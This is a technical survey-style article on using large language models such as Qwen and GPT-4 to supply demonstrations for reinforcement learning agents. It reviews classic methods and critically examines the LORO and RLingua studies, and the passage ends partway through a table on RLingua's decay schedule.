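# Using large language models to generate expert demonstrations for reinforcement learning agents

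## Learning from demonstrations, and why a language model might supply them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent gets better at a task by attempting it many times and adjusting its behaviour to the rewards it collects. The method has produced strong players of video games and board games, and researchers also apply it to robots and energy management. Its main practical drawback is that the agent can need millions or billions of steps of practice. A demonstration, a recording of a more capable player doing the task, can shorten that practice. For most of the field's history, demonstrations came from people or other programs, but since 2023 researchers have also used large language models (LLMs) to generate them. An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, and that writing describes many tasks the network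 has never practised.

### States, actions and the value of a step

An agent and its environment take turns. The environment is in some state $s$, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the joint angles of a robot arm. The agent picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a number, the reward $r$. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

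$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) shows why its value matters using a short corridor with a reward at one end. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so most positions have zero value. With $\gamma = 1$, a long detour is worth as much as the direct route. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest path has the highest value.

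Many algorithms work by estimating the action-value function $Q(s,a)$: the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and carries on from there. Given good estimates, the policy is easy, since the agent just takes the action with the highest $Q$. Q-learning improves the estimates one step at a time. After each step it computes a target,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next, and it moves $Q(s,a)$ some way towards that target. To keep discovering things, the agent also takes a random action now and then.

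The Q-learning target does not depend on how the action was chosen. As Murphy points out, Q-learning can therefore train on steps from any source, including the logs of a system that never used reinforcement learning. Such experience is usually called off-policy data because a policy other than the one being trained collected it. Off-policy learners store past steps in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly, so they can add demonstrations directly to it.

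### Ten steps and one reward

Rewards are often sparse, meaning the agent gets zero reward at almost every step and a single positive reward when it completes the whole task. This is the natural way to specify a task like "put the block there", but it makes learning hard.

A ten-step task with four possible actions at each step has $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible action sequences. If only one of them succeeds and earns a reward of 1, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until its first success, every estimate of $Q$ stays at zero because each update moves it towards a target of zero. After 100,000 attempts, the agent has about a 9% chance of having received the reward at least once.

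With one successful demonstration in the replay buffer, the learner has a reward to learn from at the start. If it replays the ten steps in order and sets each value to its update target, the first pass gives the last step a value of 1. The second pass gives the ninth step 0.9, and after ten passes the first step has its correct value, $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. The wrong actions still have value zero, so the right action has the highest value at every state. An agent that follows these values, but picks at random among the four actions a tenth of the time, completes the task in about 46% of its attempts.

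Real tasks are easier than this, because many paths usually lead to success. If a thousand of the million sequences worked, random play would find one in about 1,049 attempts. But with many paths, the demonstrated one may not be the best. A demonstration that took twelve steps to do a ten-step job would be worth only $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$ at its first step, and a learner that merely copied it would never discover the shorter path.

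In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) used demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a block and hold it at a target. The same kind of algorithm without demonstrations never solved the task, because random motions of the arm almost never produce a grasp.

Early in training, demonstrations change what the learner explores. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) compared two learners, identical except that one had human demonstrations, on a task that involved pushing a particular block onto a sensor. After five billion steps, the learner with demonstrations was making many more relevant moves but was still far from solving the task reliably, so a hard task can require a lot of training even with demonstrations.

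### Three older ways to use a demonstration

Behaviour cloning, the most direct way to learn from demonstrations, uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. It needs no reward, so it has no signal to distinguish good moves from bad ones, and its performance is limited to roughly the demonstrator's level. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) tested it on 42 Atari games in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, using recordings of a human player, and the cloned policy scored below the human in every game.

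Their own method loads the recordings into the replay buffer, keeps them there permanently, and trains on them before the agent takes a single step in the game. This is a warm start. The recordings were small, from 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game. Loading the buffer turned out not to be enough. A recording shows one action in each state and leaves the others blank, but a neural network still outputs some number for the blanks. The "max" in the Q-learning target then picks out the largest of these arbitrary numbers and spreads it backwards through the estimates. Hester and colleagues therefore added an imitation term to the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

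$$J_E = \max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a) \right] - Q(s, a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and the margin $l$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The term is zero only when the demonstrator's action scores at least 0.8 above every alternative. The method also uses ten-step returns, which add up ten observed rewards before adding an estimate of the rest. In the ten-step task above, this would carry the reward from the last step to the first in one update instead of ten passes.

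The agent trained with demonstrations outperformed the one without them over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the agent without them needed about 83 million steps on average to catch up. In 14 games, the agent trained with demonstrations eventually outperformed the best human demonstration. Hester and colleagues also tested an existing method that only fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start, and it did worse than their agent on both games they tried.

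Nair and colleagues combined the buffer and the imitation term for robot control. Their algorithm trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates $Q$. Each training batch held 1,024 steps of the robot's own experience and 128 from a separate buffer of 100 human demonstrations, and an extra loss trained the actor to imitate the demonstrator's actions. Imitation holds the actor back once it outperforms the demonstrator, so Nair and colleagues switched this loss off wherever the critic estimated a higher $Q$ for the actor's action than for the demonstrator's.

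On stacking three blocks, with a reward only for the finished tower, this method reached 99% success, while cloning alone reached 1%. Cloning followed by reinforcement learning also reached only 1%, which shows that pretraining the policy alone can bring no benefit. The actor started out competent, but the critic was untrained, and its inaccurate value estimates destroyed the actor's skill in the first round of training.

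Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did without recordings. Their teacher is an already trained network that stays available while the student practises. The student plays, and at each state it reaches, the loss includes a penalty for differing from what the teacher would have done there:

$$\ell_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_k \, H(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S).$$

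$H$ measures the mismatch between the teacher's policy $\pi_T$ and the student's policy $\pi_S$, and $\lambda_k$ is its weight at training round $k$. The student's score depends heavily on how $\lambda_k$ shrinks. On 30 three-dimensional tasks, where 100 means human level, the teacher scored 39.7 and a larger student trained without the teacher reached 51.9. With a constant weight of 1, the student plateaued at 41.2, barely above its teacher. When the weight fell from 1 to 0 over the first two billion frames, the student reached 60.8. A heavier weight that fell over four billion frames gave 50.3, slightly worse than training without a teacher.

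### When the learner leaves the demonstrator's path

Copying has a deeper weakness that more careful copying can't fix. A recording covers only the states the demonstrator visited. When the learner makes a mistake, it reaches a state where it has no example to follow, so it is likely to make another. This difference between the states a policy encounters in use and the ones it trained on is called distribution shift.

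Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the demonstrator visits, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over an episode of $T$ steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. This is a worst case, but in some examples the number of mistakes grows with the square of $T$.

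Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), brings the expert back in. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first copy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the copy act, and write down the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on everything so far, and repeat from step 2.

The extra cost over the expert is then at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error on the states the learner itself visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most linearly with $T$. If one wrong action ruins the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

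Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With plain copying, more laps from the human driver didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none of them showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the plain copy kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the data had no example of what to do right next to one.

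The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner saw only features of the screen. Information that the demonstrator has and the learner lacks is called privileged information. It makes for good demonstrations, but the learner can't fully copy them, because the reason for an action may be something the learner doesn't see.

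DAgger requires an expert to answer questions about arbitrary states throughout training. Nair and colleagues say this is why it is difficult to use in practice. People quickly tire of answering, and a planner with access to the internal state is available only where someone has built one.

### What an LLM can be asked for

An LLM can supply demonstrations at any time without being trained on the task. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies four roles for an LLM in reinforcement learning: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator. Supplying demonstrations falls mostly under decision-making. An early review, *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024), found only 24 studies within its scope that combined LLMs and reinforcement learning in any way. Its taxonomy includes a branch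 for work in which the LLM acts as the policy or helps train it.

The request to the LLM can take four forms, which differ in how many replies they need and what kind of mistake they tend to cause.

An LLM can generate demonstrations by acting in the environment itself. At each step until the episode ends, a program describes the state in words, the LLM names an action, and the environment carries it out. In LORO, an LLM plays the first ten episodes this way. The LLM can react to unexpected outcomes, and the recorded rewards come from the environment. However, every step requires a reply from the LLM, so ten episodes of 200 steps take 2,000 replies.

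An LLM can also write a whole trajectory in one reply, such as the vehicle routes in LEED or the complete worked solutions in LUFFY, where the learner is itself a language model. But errors compound over a sequence, so an LLM that gets each step right 95% of the time gets the whole ten-step task right only about 60% of the time. A plan written in advance also can't adapt if the environment behaves randomly.

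The third option is a controller program, which is code that chooses an action based on the current state. RLingua uses one to move a robot, and in Code to Control and HuGo the program becomes the policy. Once written, it can produce any number of trajectories without further replies from the language model. But an error in the code, such as a wrong threshold, recurs in every trajectory, so a thousand runs may add little coverage. Coverage is the degree to which the data contain the states and actions a good policy would visit. The kart driver's near-identical laps also had poor coverage.

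Finally, the LLM can give advice at the states the learner reaches, as the teacher does in DAgger and Kickstarting. LLM4Teach and GuidedSAC take this approach. It addresses distribution shift most directly, but it is also the form in which the number of LLM queries grows with the learner's practice. If a reply takes one second, a million replies take eleven and a half days. Fading the teacher out therefore matters for query time as well as final performance.

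The older results may not carry over fully to LLMs. The teacher in Kickstarting had practised for ten billion frames on the very tasks it taught, whereas an LLM has typically practised none. Still, demonstrations can be useful without being good. In one of Nair and colleagues' tasks, sliding a puck to a distant target, only 7 of the 100 human demonstrations succeeded, yet the learner benefited from them. This was partly because of hindsight replay, which stores each attempt a second time as if the place where the puck stopped had been the goal. However, demonstrating may not be what an LLM does best. Murphy describes work in which an LLM compares pairs of situations and a reward function is built from its preferences, which worked better than having the model choose the actions itself.

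### How to read a learning curve

Most of the evidence comes as learning curves, which plot performance against steps in the environment. A method whose curve rises earlier has better sample efficiency. Two curves may not be directly comparable if one includes steps that the other leaves out.

In Kickstarting, a student with one small teacher reached a score of 30 after 0.13 billion frames, against 0.99 billion for the unaided learner. These figures leave out the ten billion frames used to train the teacher, which is reasonable if the teacher already exists but misleading if somebody has to train it first. An LLM needs no such training in the environment, but the count should include the episodes it plays and any test runs needed to debug a controller program. Querying the LLM and training on stored data use no environment steps, so a learning curve plotted against those steps can make a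 method look efficient even when the computing bill is large.

The length of a training run also affects how useful demonstrations appear. On the Atari game Road Runner, Hester and colleagues' agent outperformed one trained without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps, after which the two performed equally well. A plot that ended at 20 million steps would show a clear advantage but not that it was temporary. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends choosing the length according to whether the question is about early learning or eventual skill, instead of copying it from previous papers.

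Luck also affects training. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that starts the random sequence used in training, can end up with very different results. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs of PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed. A band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't extend low enough to include those failures. The more common confidence interval is even less useful for showing them, because it describes how well the researchers know the average. It shrinks as they add runs, even though the spread between runs stays the same. The interquartile mean, another popular summary, drops the worst quarter of the runs before averaging, so it would leave out most of the failures in this case.

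With a 30% failure rate, three seeds will show no failures about a third of the time. If two identical algorithms are compared using three seeds each, exactly one will have no failures in about 45% of comparisons, and a reader could easily credit the difference to a demonstration.

Papers disagree on how many seeds are enough. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, plotted the same methods with 3 seeds and with 20. With 3, the bands overlapped for most of training and the order of the methods was unclear. Its interval narrowed from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five, and it concludes that further seeds add little on most tasks. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking practice, asks for at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task. *CRAX* bases its conclusion on how narrow the interval gets, while *Position* looks at how often such an interval contains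 the true value, which is too seldom with few seeds. *CRAX* also concedes that a task can look settled with few seeds when it isn't.

By that standard, most of the demonstration literature uses too few runs. Hester and colleagues averaged results over four runs per game. Nair and colleagues used five seeds for three blocks, two for four and five blocks, and one for six, citing limited computing power. Their 32% success rate on the six-block tower comes from a single run.

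## LORO: a language model plays the first ten episodes

The simplest way to get demonstrations from a language model is to let it play. Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, do this for ten episodes and then never call the language model again. Their method, LORO (short for LLM Off-policy pre-train, RL On-policy), has three stages:

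1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model with seven billion parameters, plays ten episodes. It picks every action, and a program stores each state, action and reward.
2. A small neural network trains on these records for 1,000 updates without acting in the environment.
3. The network plays all the remaining episodes and keeps learning from them.

In five of the six test tasks, the agent chooses from a short list of actions. The learner for these tasks is DDQN, a form of Q-learning in which one network picks the best next action and an older copy of it estimates that action's value. The sixth task, Pendulum, needs a continuous amount of torque, so its learner is SAC (soft actor-critic), which trains a policy and a value estimate together. Both methods are off-policy, so they can train on Qwen's steps. Duong and colleagues call the unaided learner "on-policy", meaning only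 that it collects its own data.

Qwen's ten episodes yield roughly 500 to 3,000 steps. Each update draws 256 of them, so pretraining goes over every step about 85 to 512 times. The pseudocode keeps Qwen's steps in the data set permanently, but in the experiments the learner used only its own steps once pretraining ended. This difference matters for the guarantee that LORO borrows.

### What Qwen reads and what it replies

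The fixed part of each request tells Qwen that it is an expert game player, explains the rules and numbers the possible actions. The part that changes gives the current state and ends with "Think step by step", so Qwen writes out its reasoning before it names an action. This chain-of-thought prompting was essential. When Duong and colleagues asked for the action alone, Qwen played badly, and taking a majority vote over several such answers didn't help.

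The printed samples show how uneven the reasoning is. In CartPole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. When the pole leans slightly to the right and is rotating further right, Qwen decides to push the cart left to "counteract" the tilt. This tips the pole further, because the cart should move right, under the falling pole. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in it. A different model, trained to reason at length, assumes a five-by-five grid and makes up the positions of the holes. It decides to go right, then gives the number for going left.

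Some mistakes came from how the program reads the model's replies. It takes the last number in the reply as the action, and Duong and colleagues saw it pick the wrong number fairly often. They also numbered the actions from one because the model tended to choose action zero.

Qwen received help that the learner didn't. In Pendulum, where the player swings a rod upright and holds it there, the learner sees the coordinates of the rod's tip and its speed of rotation. The program converted these into an angle and a direction of rotation for Qwen. Qwen played Pendulum very well, and Duong and colleagues suspect that this conversion is the reason. In FrozenLake and in CliffWalking, a grid with a cliff along one edge, the program added a list of the rewards at each location Qwen had visited to the prompt. Duong and colleagues describe this memory as necessary for solving FrozenLake. Falling into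 a hole ends the episode, so a list of holes is useful only if it carries over to the next one. The 7B model did poorly when given a raw log of past moves instead of a short summary.

This is a mild kind of privileged information. The learner can still copy Qwen's actions, because the best action depends only on things the learner can see. But the help makes Qwen's play a poor guide to how well a language model would do in a task with a less carefully prepared state description.

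### Six small tasks

| Task | Reward | Extra help for Qwen | Episodes | Best policy reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 for each step the pole stays up | none | 150 | yes |
| Pendulum | higher the nearer the rod is to upright | angle and direction of rotation | 200 | yes |
| FrozenLake | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | list of past rewards by location | 150 | yes |
| CliffWalking | −1 per step, −100 for the cliff | list of past rewards by location | 200 | yes |
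| Pong (from state features) | points won and lost | none; both players of the data get the ball's velocity | 200 | no |
| MountainCar | −1 per step until the flag | none | 300 | no |

Where the table has "yes", the unaided learner also found the best policy, but later than LORO. In Pong and MountainCar neither learner found it, though LORO finished ahead. Duong and colleagues report that LORO needed between a tenth and a half of the unaided learner's data and collected up to four times its cumulative reward. The fourfold figure can only come from a task with positive rewards, such as CartPole or FrozenLake, because in CliffWalking or MountainCar four times the reward would mean four times the penalty.

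The learning curves include Qwen's ten episodes, so the comparison fairly counts the environment steps used for demonstrations, which papers often fail to do. The curves don't account for the compute used by the language model, which ran on two H100s, powerful data-centre processors, to help a small network learn tasks of this size.

Each curve averages five seeds, with a band of one standard error, so occasional failed runs could go unseen. The CartPole results deserve particular caution. Duong and colleagues show a case in which LORO did worse on CartPole than the unaided learner, and suggest that the task may be too easy for help to matter. They also say the 7B model is fragile on CartPole with ten episodes and 1,000 pretraining updates, which are the settings of the main experiment. They presented LORO as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a large machine learning conference. The evidence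 is suggestive, as one would expect from a workshop poster, and comes from tasks that researchers use for quick checks.

### Which part of the method does the work

One ablation (an experiment that removes or swaps one part of a method) changed the source of the pretraining data. Qwen's data helped, but data from a random policy or from a learner starting from scratch didn't, so early training alone doesn't explain the gain.

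Another experiment compared LORO with a version that skips pretraining and mixes Qwen's steps into the learner's own data. LORO did better, but it both pretrains on Qwen's steps and then discards them. The experiment didn't include a learner that pretrains and keeps the steps, so the result supports pretraining but gives no evidence that discarding the steps helps.

It is also unclear what the network learns from pretraining. DDQN takes the value of the next state from an older copy of the network, and with the reported settings it refreshes this copy every 1,000 updates. If the interval counts training updates, as it normally does, the copy stays untrained throughout pretraining, and every target is the observed reward plus an arbitrary number. In the ten-step task with a single reward at the end, the network would learn a value for the last step and nothing about the other nine. In CartPole,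 it would learn that everything Qwen did is worth about 1. In CliffWalking, it could learn which moves carry a penalty of 100, but that is much less than a policy. Duong and colleagues conjecture that pretraining helps by "overfitting" the network to Qwen's good data. They tried different numbers of pretraining updates and found no clear effect.

The size of the language model made no clear difference either, except that the 0.5B model was useless. Collecting more episodes, fine-tuning the model on its own play and using a model trained for long reasoning also brought no clear gain. Duong and colleagues conclude that a more capable language model doesn't automatically make a better demonstrator. The tasks may be too small to reveal a difference, since the learning curves will look alike if both the 7B and the 32B model give the learner enough to find the best policy quickly.

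### The borrowed guarantee

LORO depends on the assumption that following Qwen's policy can produce trajectories that "sufficiently cover" an optimal policy. Qwen doesn't have to play well, as long as it at least sometimes passes through the states and actions that a good player would use. Duong and colleagues don't quantify "sufficiently", and they take the idea, along with a guarantee, from *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022).

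Song and colleagues do give a number. Let $f_h(s,a)$ be a candidate estimate of $Q$ at step $h$ of the episode, and let $\mathcal{T}f_{h+1}$ be the target computed from the estimate for the next step. The gap between the two is the estimate's error. For a policy $\pi$ and stored data $\nu$, the coefficient is

$$C_\pi = \max_f \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathcal{T}f_{h+1} - f_h\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[(\mathcal{T}f_{h+1} - f_h)^2\right]}},$$

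or zero if the ratio is negative. The top averages over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits, and the bottom over the stored data. When $C_\pi$ is small, an estimate that fits the data can't be badly wrong along the path of $\pi$. When the data miss part of that path, an estimate can be perfect on the data and wrong exactly where it matters, and $C_\pi$ can be infinite.

With $\pi^*$ the optimal policy, the algorithm of Song and colleagues finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal using a total of about

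$$d\,H^3 \left(\frac{V_{\max}\, C_{\pi^*}}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

stored and fresh samples, up to constants and logarithms. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $H$ the length of an episode, $d$ a measure of how complicated the environment is, $|\mathcal{F}|$ the number of candidate estimates and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Doubling $C$ quadruples the data.

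Coverage in this sense is different from quality. Song and colleagues tested their algorithm on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using 100,000 stored steps. Even when half of those steps came from random play, the algorithm learned much faster than a standard exploration method, while behaviour cloning failed completely. A language model that plays badly could therefore still be a good source of data, as long as some of its attempts go the right way.

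Qwen's MountainCar episodes may all fail. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the driver has to rock back and forth. In the printed sample, Qwen accelerates straight at the hill from rest. Several baselines score −200 on this task, the score for never reaching the flag. If all of Qwen's episodes also score −200, the data contain no example of reaching the flag and the assumption does not hold.

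Even with good coverage, the guarantee doesn't apply to the version of LORO that works. Song and colleagues proved it for an algorithm that fits its estimates to the stored data in every round. The proof requires the error on the stored data to stay small throughout, because that controls the error along the optimal path. They warn that warm-starting on the data and then switching to ordinary practice, as LORO's experiments do, is "quite different" and may make the learner forget what it learned.

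The mixing variant is closer to the theorem's setting, but the theorem assumes at least as much stored data as fresh data, and LORO has ten stored episodes against 140 to 290 fresh ones. The mixing variant also did worse than the other one, and the theory can't explain why. The bound makes no comparison with an unaided learner, so it wouldn't establish a saving even where it held.

### Dropping the data

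Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a pretrained learner loses its data in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, using harder tasks than LORO's. In a simulated robot kitchen task, two common methods fell to almost zero success at the start of practice and never recovered. A third recovered but struggled to improve on its pretrained level.

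These methods pretrain pessimistically, assigning low values to actions the data don't contain. When practice begins, the learner tries such actions and uses their low values in its targets, which lowers the values of the actions leading to them. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". By the time the estimates recover, the policy has lost its skill. Keeping the old data prevents the collapse but slows later learning. Zhou and colleagues instead freeze the pretrained policy, let it act for 5,000 steps, add those steps to the buffer, and only then start updating.

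LORO has no such stage. DDQN and SAC aren't pessimistic, so this spiral is less of a threat, but LORO risks the opposite problem, overestimating the value of actions that Qwen never tried. Its tasks are also so short that relearning takes little time. The extra stage isn't always necessary. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, a 2026 study, prefilling the buffer this way made learning more stable on a walking robot and a race car, but a robot arm learned well without it.

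*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting whichever is stronger, the pretrained policy or the data set. This rule's predictions strongly matched the results in 45 of 63 cases, and the results went in the opposite direction in only 3. In LORO, the learner soon plays better than Qwen did, so the rule would favour protecting the network over the data. That would fit the ablation, but this interpretation was made after the results were known.

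A value estimate without its data can also be no help. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, study a learner that starts with a pretrained $Q$ and no data, as LORO does. They construct a family of environments in which the pretrained $Q$ is close to correct everywhere, but any algorithm needs as many episodes as one starting from scratch. The same slightly wrong $Q$ fits every environment in the family, so the learner can't use it to work out which one it is in. This result applies when the learner has to get closer to optimal than the size of the error in its $Q$.

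They also find a condition under which the pretrained $Q$ does help. Suppose each of its values is either exactly right or wrong by at least $\beta$, and the chance of meeting a wrong value at any step is at most $\rho$, whatever policy the agent follows. Their algorithm then needs about $\min(\epsilon/\beta + \rho,\ 1)$ times as many episodes as the usual bound to get within $\epsilon$ of optimal. With $\beta = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.1$, that is 15% of the usual number.

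LORO is unlikely to satisfy this. "Whatever policy" includes one that goes straight to states Qwen never visited, so after ten episodes $\rho$ could be close to 1 and the saving close to zero. A network is probably not exactly right anywhere after 1,000 updates. LORO also lacks the check in Li and Zhang's algorithm, which uses the pretrained value only where the learner's own experience has confirmed it.

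### What ten episodes can be worth

For grids like FrozenLake and CliffWalking, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, derive a bound that makes the exchange rate explicit. Their setting allows the old data to come from a slightly different environment. In LORO, Qwen plays the real game, so that complication drops out, and the learner's shortfall from optimal is at most about

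$$H\sqrt{\frac{S}{N/C + K/A}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $N$ the number of stored episodes and $K$ the number of practice episodes. $C$ measures mismatch: it is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the best policy visits them and how often the demonstrator does.

One stored episode is therefore worth $A/C$ practice episodes. With four actions and a perfect demonstrator ($C = 1$), Qwen's ten episodes would be worth 40 practice episodes. A learner that needed 60 episodes unaided would then need only 20 of its own, or 30 including Qwen's, which is a twofold saving. If Qwen makes some necessary move a tenth as often as the best policy, $C$ is 10 and its ten episodes replace only four practice episodes, so using Qwen increases the total. These estimates are rough because they come from bounds that omit constants and assume an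 algorithm that keeps the data. By this estimate, the low end of LORO's reported saving is plausible, but the tenfold end would require a nearly perfect demonstrator and a task that the unaided learner solves quickly.

*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) studies a harder question: when does old data slow the growth of the total reward lost over a long run of practice? This takes much more data. With good coverage, the old episodes must outnumber the practice episodes, and any difference between the old and new environments must be small. Ten episodes are too few for this, whatever their quality, and can only help the learner through its early attempts. That may be enough for a task of 150 episodes, but it suggests that the relative savings would shrink on longer tasks.

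Their algorithm keeps two estimates of how the environment behaves, one from practice alone and one from practice and old data together, and considers only possibilities consistent with both. The bound on its losses is therefore never worse than that of a learner without the old data, even when those data are useless. LORO has no equivalent protection, so it can do worse than the unaided learner, as it did in the CartPole case.

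How much a language model contributes also depends on its knowledge of the task. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) tests this in one-step decision problems, where a language model predicts rewards and the learner treats the predictions as extra data. A prompt written for the task cut losses by 19% in news recommendation. A generic prompt increased losses, as did using the model on tasks whose features it could not interpret. The method reduces the weight on the predictions as real data come in. LORO is safer because Qwen chooses the actions but the environment supplies the rewards and next states. If Qwen lacks relevant knowledge, the ten episodes are wasted, but the outcomes in the data are still real.

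## RLingua: a language model writes a robot controller

In LORO, Qwen had to reply at every step of its ten episodes. A language model that writes a controller program doesn't have to do this. In *RLingua*, an early and clear example from robotics, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write Python code to control a robot arm and used that code to guide a reinforcement learner.

The robot is a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper. In one step the gripper can move at most 5 cm along each axis and, in the harder tasks, turn at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. No motion planner handles longer movements, so crossing the table takes many small steps. The reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The agent learns with TD3, an off-policy algorithm with one actor and two critics, which uses the lower of the critics' two estimates in its targets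 to reduce overestimation.

### Phases first, then code

In the first request, GPT-4 only has to break the task into phases. For moving a 4 cm cube, the request includes a description of the robot and the cube, a question about how many phases the movement has, and a sentence pattern with blanks for the phase number and the location. GPT-4 answered with nine phases: go above the cube, open the gripper, move down to the cube, close the gripper, lift, go above the target, move down, open the gripper, and back away.

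The second request is for a Python function that reads the positions of the gripper, the cube and the target and returns the next movement. It includes the numbers GPT-4 needs, for example that fingers less than 4 cm apart count as closed and fingers more than 6 cm apart as open. An expert writes most of both requests once for each robot, and the user adds a description of the task and any hints.

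GPT-4's first draft could not have worked, because it opened the fingers whenever they were less than 6 cm apart. Closing them on a 4 cm cube brings them below 6 cm, so the gripper would let go at the next step, and the program could never reach the line that carries the cube to the target. The user told GPT-4 that after grasping an object, the robot should hold it firmly and move it to the target, and didn't mention code. GPT-4 then added a variable that records whether the cube is in the gripper and made the program open the fingers only when it isn't.

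The revised program is still fragile. It counts the cube as held when the fingers are at most 4 cm apart, which is exactly the cube's width, so a slightly higher reading would make the gripper let go. GPT-4's nine-phase plan was to approach the cube from above, but the code moves the gripper toward it in a straight line. The table in this simulator has little friction, so a gripper that bumps the cube can knock it out of reach. Chen and colleagues say this sensitivity is the main reason GPT-4's programs sometimes fail at pushing, sliding and picking up.

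Feedback alone was not enough for tasks in which the gripper has to both turn and move. For these, the prompt includes a finished program for a different task, pushing a button, with comments explaining almost every decision. GPT-4 has to follow this program's structure. According to one comment, the program has to check the condition for the last phase first, because a gripper that is ready to press the button may also pass the test for being above it.

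Writing such a template takes an expert, which weakens the claim that anyone can use the method. The generated code can also contain mistakes. GPT-4's program for taking a chicken off a grill uses a variable for whether the gripper is open, but the function doesn't receive it as an input, so the program would crash unless the surrounding code defined it. The prompt may have caused this mistake, since it lists four inputs but then limits GPT-4 to "these 3 variables".

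### Two buffers and a program that fades out

The program and the learner share control of the arm. At each step, the program picks the action with probability $p$, and the learner picks it otherwise. Steps taken by the program go into one replay buffer, $R_{\text{LLM}}$, and steps taken by the learner go into another, $R_{\text{RL}}$. The actor then trains on both:

$$\ell_{\text{actor}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \in R_{\text{RL}}} Q(s, \pi(s)) \; + \; \lambda_{\text{IM}}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a) \in R_{\text{LLM}}} \|\pi(s) - a\|^2.$$

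The first term rewards the actor for actions that the critic values highly. The second penalises it for differing from the program in states where the program acted. Chen and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign, which would train the actor to choose the actions that the critic values least. The weight $\lambda_{\text{IM}}$ is 1 in all the experiments.

Nair and colleagues also used two buffers and an imitation term, but their critic learned from the demonstrations. RLingua trains its critic only on $R_{\text{RL}}$, and its imitation term uses only states and actions. If the program makes the final move that completes a task, the reward is therefore stored but never used. The demonstrations affect the critic only indirectly, by moving the arm into states where the learner then acts.

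Sharing control step by step has an advantage over recording whole episodes, because the program acts in states that the learner's mistakes have led to. Chen and colleagues compare this to DAgger. The program answers instantly, so it could label every state the learner visits, but RLingua stores the program's answer only for the steps where the program takes control.

The program's share of control shrinks as the learner improves. After every step in the environment, the algorithm multiplies $p$ by a constant $\lambda$ just below 1, so after $k$ steps

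$$p_k = 0.25\,\lambda^k.$$

The five simpler tasks use $\lambda = 0.99995$ and the harder ones use $\lambda = 0.999999$. The small difference has a large effect:

| Steps so far | Program's share, $\lambda = 0.99995$ | Program's share, $\lambda = 0.999999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
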